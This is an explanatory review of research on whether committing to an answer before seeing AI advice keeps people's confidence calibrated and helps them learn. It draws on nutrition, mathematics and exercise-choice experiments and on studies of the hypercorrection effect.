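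Among the 90 people who used the AI as an adviser, final confidence was even closer to the AI's level than initial confidence, differing by an average of 3.0 points rather than 7.9. Confidence of around 80% was reasonable for these final answers, because they matched the AI's in 88% of cases and so their accuracy must have been between 68% and 92%. The same confidence becomes a problem when people apply it to answers they reach alone.

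The drift also makes the change in confidence harder to measure. Suppose someone's confidence averages 70% before they first use the AI. After a few dozen cases, it averages 76% before each piece of advice and 81% after it. The two ratings on each case differ by 5 points on average, but the person's confidence has risen by 11 points since the start. Researchers can measure the full rise only if they also record confidence before people first use the AI.

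### Does the earlier rating protect people?

Nobody appears to have compared people who rate their confidence before AI advice with people who don't, but the experiments above show that an early rating isn't enough to prevent the problem. Bo and colleagues' participants rated every initial answer and still gained confidence when they adopted wrong advice. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the early ratings themselves drifted.

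Rating your confidence before seeing the AI's advice could either restrain your confidence afterwards or inflate it. Someone who has recorded 60% might hesitate to jump to 95% because the AI agreed. But someone who has recorded 85% has a strong opinion to protect, and a prior opinion can itself produce misplaced confidence. In three studies by Yaniv on using other people's estimates, participants who held an opinion beforehand were less accurate but more confident than "blindfolded" participants who didn't. The studies tested the effect of having an opinion, not of rating it, so they give only indirect reason to doubt that an earlier rating restrains confidence.

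The experiment outlined earlier, in which only a random half of participants rate their initial answers, would settle the question if everyone also rated their final answers.

Until someone runs that experiment, it is safest to assume that an early confidence rating can reveal unwarranted increases in confidence but doesn't prevent them. The feedback in *As Confidence Aligns* showed people how often they were right, which a rating alone can't do. Even to reveal the problem, someone has to compare the ratings with the outcomes. A bank could do this for approved loans, since it eventually learns who repaid. If its officers went from 80% to 94% sure of repayment whenever the AI agreed with them, but only 80% of those borrowers repaid, the officers should stop treating the AI's agreement as a reason for more confidence.

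## Whether committing first helps people learn

A bank that makes its loan officers answer before seeing the AI's advice may also hope they will get better at judging loans. Learning here means performing better later, on new cases, without the AI. An officer who copies an AI that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, but may be no better than before at judging loans alone.

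Performance during practice and later performance without AI can move in opposite directions. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar result from 354 people who solved fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, and could get a solution by typing "answer?", but lost access without warning for the last three. They did worse on those three problems and persisted less than people who had worked alone throughout. Some of them may have known how to solve the problems but been less willing to try, so a lower unaided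 score doesn't always indicate a loss of knowledge.

In both experiments, people could ask the AI for help without trying the problem first. Making them try might protect their learning, for two reasons.

### Why an attempt might help

Someone who attempts a problem before reading an explanation finds out where they get stuck, so they know what to look for. For example, a student who has failed to work out the average speed of a two-part journey will notice the step they missed when they read the solution. If they had read it first, every step might have seemed obvious, and they might never have discovered which one they couldn't have come up with.

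The other reason comes from research on memory. In 2001, Butterfield and Metcalfe found that once people had seen the right answers, they were most likely to correct the mistakes they had been most confident about. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a strongly held answer should be harder to replace. Someone who is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia is more likely to remember "Canberra" after being corrected than someone who guessed Sydney.

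The effect seems fairly robust. *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect* (2010) reports that delaying the feedback doesn't weaken it, though delays in experiments are far shorter than the years a bank may wait to learn whether a borrower repays. Butler, Fazio and Marsh still found the effect after a week, but some of the confident mistakes had come back (*The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*). *Hypercorrection of high-confidence errors in the classroom* (2018) points out that most of the evidence comes from trivia questions in laboratories.

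Hypercorrection is a reason to have people answer before they see the right answer, but not to have them rate their confidence. The researchers collect ratings to compare confident mistakes with unsure ones. Someone who is certain that Sydney is Australia's capital would presumably be just as certain if nobody asked.

### When the correction may be wrong

Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) report in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* that people easily correct confident mistakes if the feedback gives the correct answer. AI advice sometimes doesn't give the correct answer. Bhandari, Meyer and Pardos (2025) warn that false information in feedback from language models may discourage or mislead students.

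In *Memory and truth*, Metcalfe and Eich tested what happens when feedback is false. Students answered general-knowledge questions, rated their confidence, and then saw an answer in red that they had to memorise. In two of the experiments, with 24 and 40 students, the red answer was true or false at random. Students remembered the red answer better after a confident mistake than after an unsure one, even when the red answer was also wrong. But when their first answer had been right, confidence didn't help them remember a false one.

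At the end, Metcalfe and Eich asked students for the true answers. On questions they had answered correctly before seeing a false answer, students were still right 69% of the time in one experiment and 87% in the other. Their own knowledge partly protected them from the false answers, a protection they lacked on questions they had first got wrong.

The number of options therefore matters. On a two-option question, a person who disagrees with wrong advice must be right, and may know enough to resist it. With more options, the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. For example, a doctor might confidently diagnose influenza in a patient who has dengue fever, then wrongly learn from the AI that the illness was a cold.

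Uncertainty about the feedback may weaken learning even when the feedback is true. In another of Metcalfe and Eich's experiments, the red answer was true whenever the student had made a mistake, but nobody told the students this. On the final test, they correctly answered 48% of the questions they had first got wrong. The figure was 66% in the other experiment, where a message told students whether each red answer was true. The advantage for confident mistakes lasted until the final test only when students saw these messages. The size of the difference is uncertain because the experiments had 29 students each and didn't randomly assign students between them.

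Relying on hypercorrection is also a problem when an AI supplies the corrections, because the disagreements that should be most memorable can be the ones in which the AI is usually wrong. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on two-option questions, and its errors are independent of the person's. If a well-calibrated person is 60% sure and the AI disagrees, the AI is right 73% of the time. If they are 90% sure, it is right only 31% of the time. An overconfident person who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time gets better corrections, since the AI is right in 63% of these disagreements.

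### Nutrition decisions with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested the answer-first procedure directly. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three different questions on each fact, the first without help, the second with the kind of help being tested, and the third without help to measure learning.

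For some facts, a simulated AI gave people recommendations, explanations or both. For others, people answered without AI and then learned whether they were right, either with or without the explanation. Everyone worked under all three conditions, with different facts in each.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the room for improvement. If someone's score rises,

$$\text{improvement} = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

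A person whose score rises from 50% to 75% has an improvement of 0.5. If the score falls, the formula divides the change by the first score instead, so a drop from 50% to 25% gives −0.5. The table shows the average improvement on the final questions for each of the three experiments.

| Help from the AI | People | Learning with the AI | Learning when told only right or wrong | Learning when told right or wrong, with explanation |
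|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation from the start | 251 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three kinds of AI help improved decisions while the help was available. In the answer-first experiment, the improvement was 0.39, compared with 0.11 and 0.18 in the conditions without AI. People improved by switching to the AI's answers. But when they later saw the same fact without the AI, they did no better than if they had only been told "Correct" or "Not quite".

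The comparison with the last column is even less favourable. In both conditions, people committed to an answer and then saw the right answer and the same explanation, but they learned much more when these were presented as feedback than as AI advice (p < 0.0001). The AI was always right, but the instructions said it was right most of the time, so people had some reason to discount its advice. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may also have examined feedback on their performance more carefully than optional advice.

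Doubt about the AI can't be the whole explanation, because people did learn from the AI's explanations when there was no recommendation, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right in that condition either. They read that avocados are a significant source of fat and had to work out for themselves which meal contained more of it. People who saw a recommendation could accept or reject it without using the explanation.

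Research on navigation aids shows the same pattern. Gajos and Mamykina describe an experiment by Dey and colleagues in which one group saw their position on a map and another also saw arrows showing where to turn. The groups found their way equally well, but the one without arrows learned more about the area.

Making people think before they see advice doesn't ensure that they think about the advice afterwards. The answer-first procedure gives them a reason to study the meals, but once the recommendation appears, they only have to decide whether to switch. In the condition that produced learning, people didn't give an initial answer. Gajos and Mamykina didn't test having people answer first, see an explanation without a recommendation, and then answer again.

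The evidence for explanations alone has some weaknesses. The three kinds of AI help were tested in separate experiments, and participants in the one without recommendations were mostly paid workers, while those in the other two were mostly unpaid volunteers. However, the result held when Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with volunteers only. Green arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only condition and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have drawn more attention to the explanation.

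Across the original experiment and its replication, people high in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone (0.39) than people low in it (0.26). The two groups learned about equally from ordinary feedback. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiments don't show what people would learn from wrong explanations. Nor can they show whether the learning lasted, because they took a median of six minutes.

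### Mathematics problems before or after the explanation

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer benefit from trying first. About 1,200 online workers practised problems like those in the SAT, an American college admission test. The researchers randomly assigned them to attempt each problem before or after seeing the correct answer. Some saw only the answer, while others also saw an explanation from either standard GPT-4 or GPT-4 instructed to act like a human tutor. Everyone then solved new problems of the same kind without help.

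People who tried first did better on the test, whether or not they had seen an explanation. EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup* puts the advantage at more than 10% among people who saw explanations. Explanations helped whether they came before or after an attempt, but they helped more after one.

Practice scores can be misleading when people see the answer first. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that people who saw the answer first, along with an explanation, got about 85% to 90% of the practice problems right, but only about 50% to 60% of the test problems. Much of their practice was probably copying. Trying first may therefore help only because it makes people practise, which is still a good reason to require an attempt.

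In this experiment, people who tried first were then told the true answer. The experiment is therefore more like the feedback conditions in the nutrition experiments than the answer-first procedure with an AI that may be wrong. An initial attempt could help mainly because the true answer then shows people what to fix.

A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues tested explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the correct answer. This is plausible for mathematics, because an explanation can teach the right method despite an arithmetic error. It is less likely to hold when the lesson is a single fact, such as whether avocados are high in fat, because an explanation that gets the fact wrong leaves no method to learn.

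The test also had only two problems and came after a one-minute break, according to EdTech Evolved. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* adds that no group in the experiment used ordinary textbook explanations, so the results can't show that an AI tutor is better than a book.

### Explanations that answer the person's own choice

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tried to get people to engage with an explanation even when it came with a recommendation. Their 628 participants chose the best of seven forms of exercise for fictional people. For a 62-year-old who wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, many participants would choose resistance training, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one focuses on the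 difference between the two choices, in this case how much they improve flexibility.

In one group, the AI contrasted its choice of exercise with the alternative the researchers predicted most people would favour, so it didn't need to ask for an answer first. In another group, people answered first and the AI contrasted its choice with theirs, or gave an ordinary explanation if they had chosen the same exercise. In a further group, the AI contrasted its choice with a randomly chosen exercise.

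Everyone answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then another five alone. The AI was right in about 71% of cases. The percentages below are adjusted for people's scores on the first five questions, and the last column gives the difference, in standard deviations, from the group without AI.

| Group | Right answers on the later test | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
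| No AI | 32% | |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | not significant |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 0.40 |
| Answer first, contrast with own choice | 43% | 0.47 |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 47% | 0.65 |

Unlike in the nutrition experiment, people who answered first did learn something, but not significantly more than people who saw ordinary explanations from the start. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.40). Detecting a difference that small would take about 600 people in each group, and the reported statistics imply that these groups had about 135 each. Buçinca and colleagues therefore can't rule out a modest benefit.

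Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown that answering first was responsible, because the two groups also saw different kinds of explanation. The fairest test of timing is between the two groups with sensible contrasts. Of these, the group that didn't have to answer first scored slightly higher, though again not significantly. The group that answered first didn't score higher even though the AI had their actual choices to work from, which should have made its explanations more relevant.

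Answering first didn't improve decisions during the 14 cases with AI either. People who answered first got 57% right, compared with 58% for people given ordinary explanations, and followed 59% of the AI's wrong suggestions, compared with 58%. Buçinca and colleagues think an argument aimed at someone's own choice may be especially persuasive, even when the AI is wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% while working with the AI, but didn't apply this rule to the group that had no AI. Comparisons with that group could therefore make all four kinds of AI help look better than they were.

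### Does learning require true feedback?

The benefit of trying first is clearest in the mathematics experiment, where people then found out the correct answer. The nutrition experiments support this, since people who had committed to an answer learned from feedback but not from AI advice with the same content. Yet people also learned from the AI's explanations alone, and from its contrasts in the exercise task, although Buçinca and colleagues describe no feedback on correct answers. Such feedback therefore isn't essential for learning, but it may be what makes an initial answer useful.

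It is harder to explain why people who answered first learned in the exercise task but not in the nutrition task. The contrast could be the reason, but Gajos and Mamykina also wrote their nutrition explanations to cover only what favoured one meal over the other. Repetition may have mattered more, because each nutrition fact came up only once with the AI's help, while all 14 exercise cases depended on the same few considerations, such as a person's goals and fitness. The comparison groups also differed, because the nutrition group without AI at least heard whether its answers were right.

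A loan officer's situation combines features of both tasks. The same considerations come up in file after file, which should help, but the officer finds out whether a loan was repaid only years later, and only for the loans the bank approved. The officer may also learn the AI's mistakes along with what it gets right. If the AI underrates applicants with short credit histories, an officer who studies its explanations could learn to underrate them too.

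### Learning how confident to be

Three groups of researchers tested learning after an initial answer, but none measured whether people's calibration improved along with their performance. To measure this, they would have needed participants to state their confidence in each answer on the later test.

Buçinca and colleagues asked people how competent they felt. Among people who worked with an AI, these ratings didn't correlate with how much they had learned. People who answered first felt less competent than the other groups with AI, although they hadn't learned significantly less than any of them. Repeated criticism from an AI may discourage people even when they are improving. Kumar and colleagues found that people who saw explanations felt they had learned more, and on average they had, but this doesn't show that the individuals who felt they had learned the most had in fact learned the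 most.

Ma and colleagues found that people were better calibrated and had higher unaided accuracy after feedback on their confidence, but the study tested training rather than the effect of committing before seeing advice. In *As Confidence Aligns*, people's confidence drifted towards the AI's even though they rated their confidence in every initial answer. Without feedback, most of that drift remained when they worked alone again.
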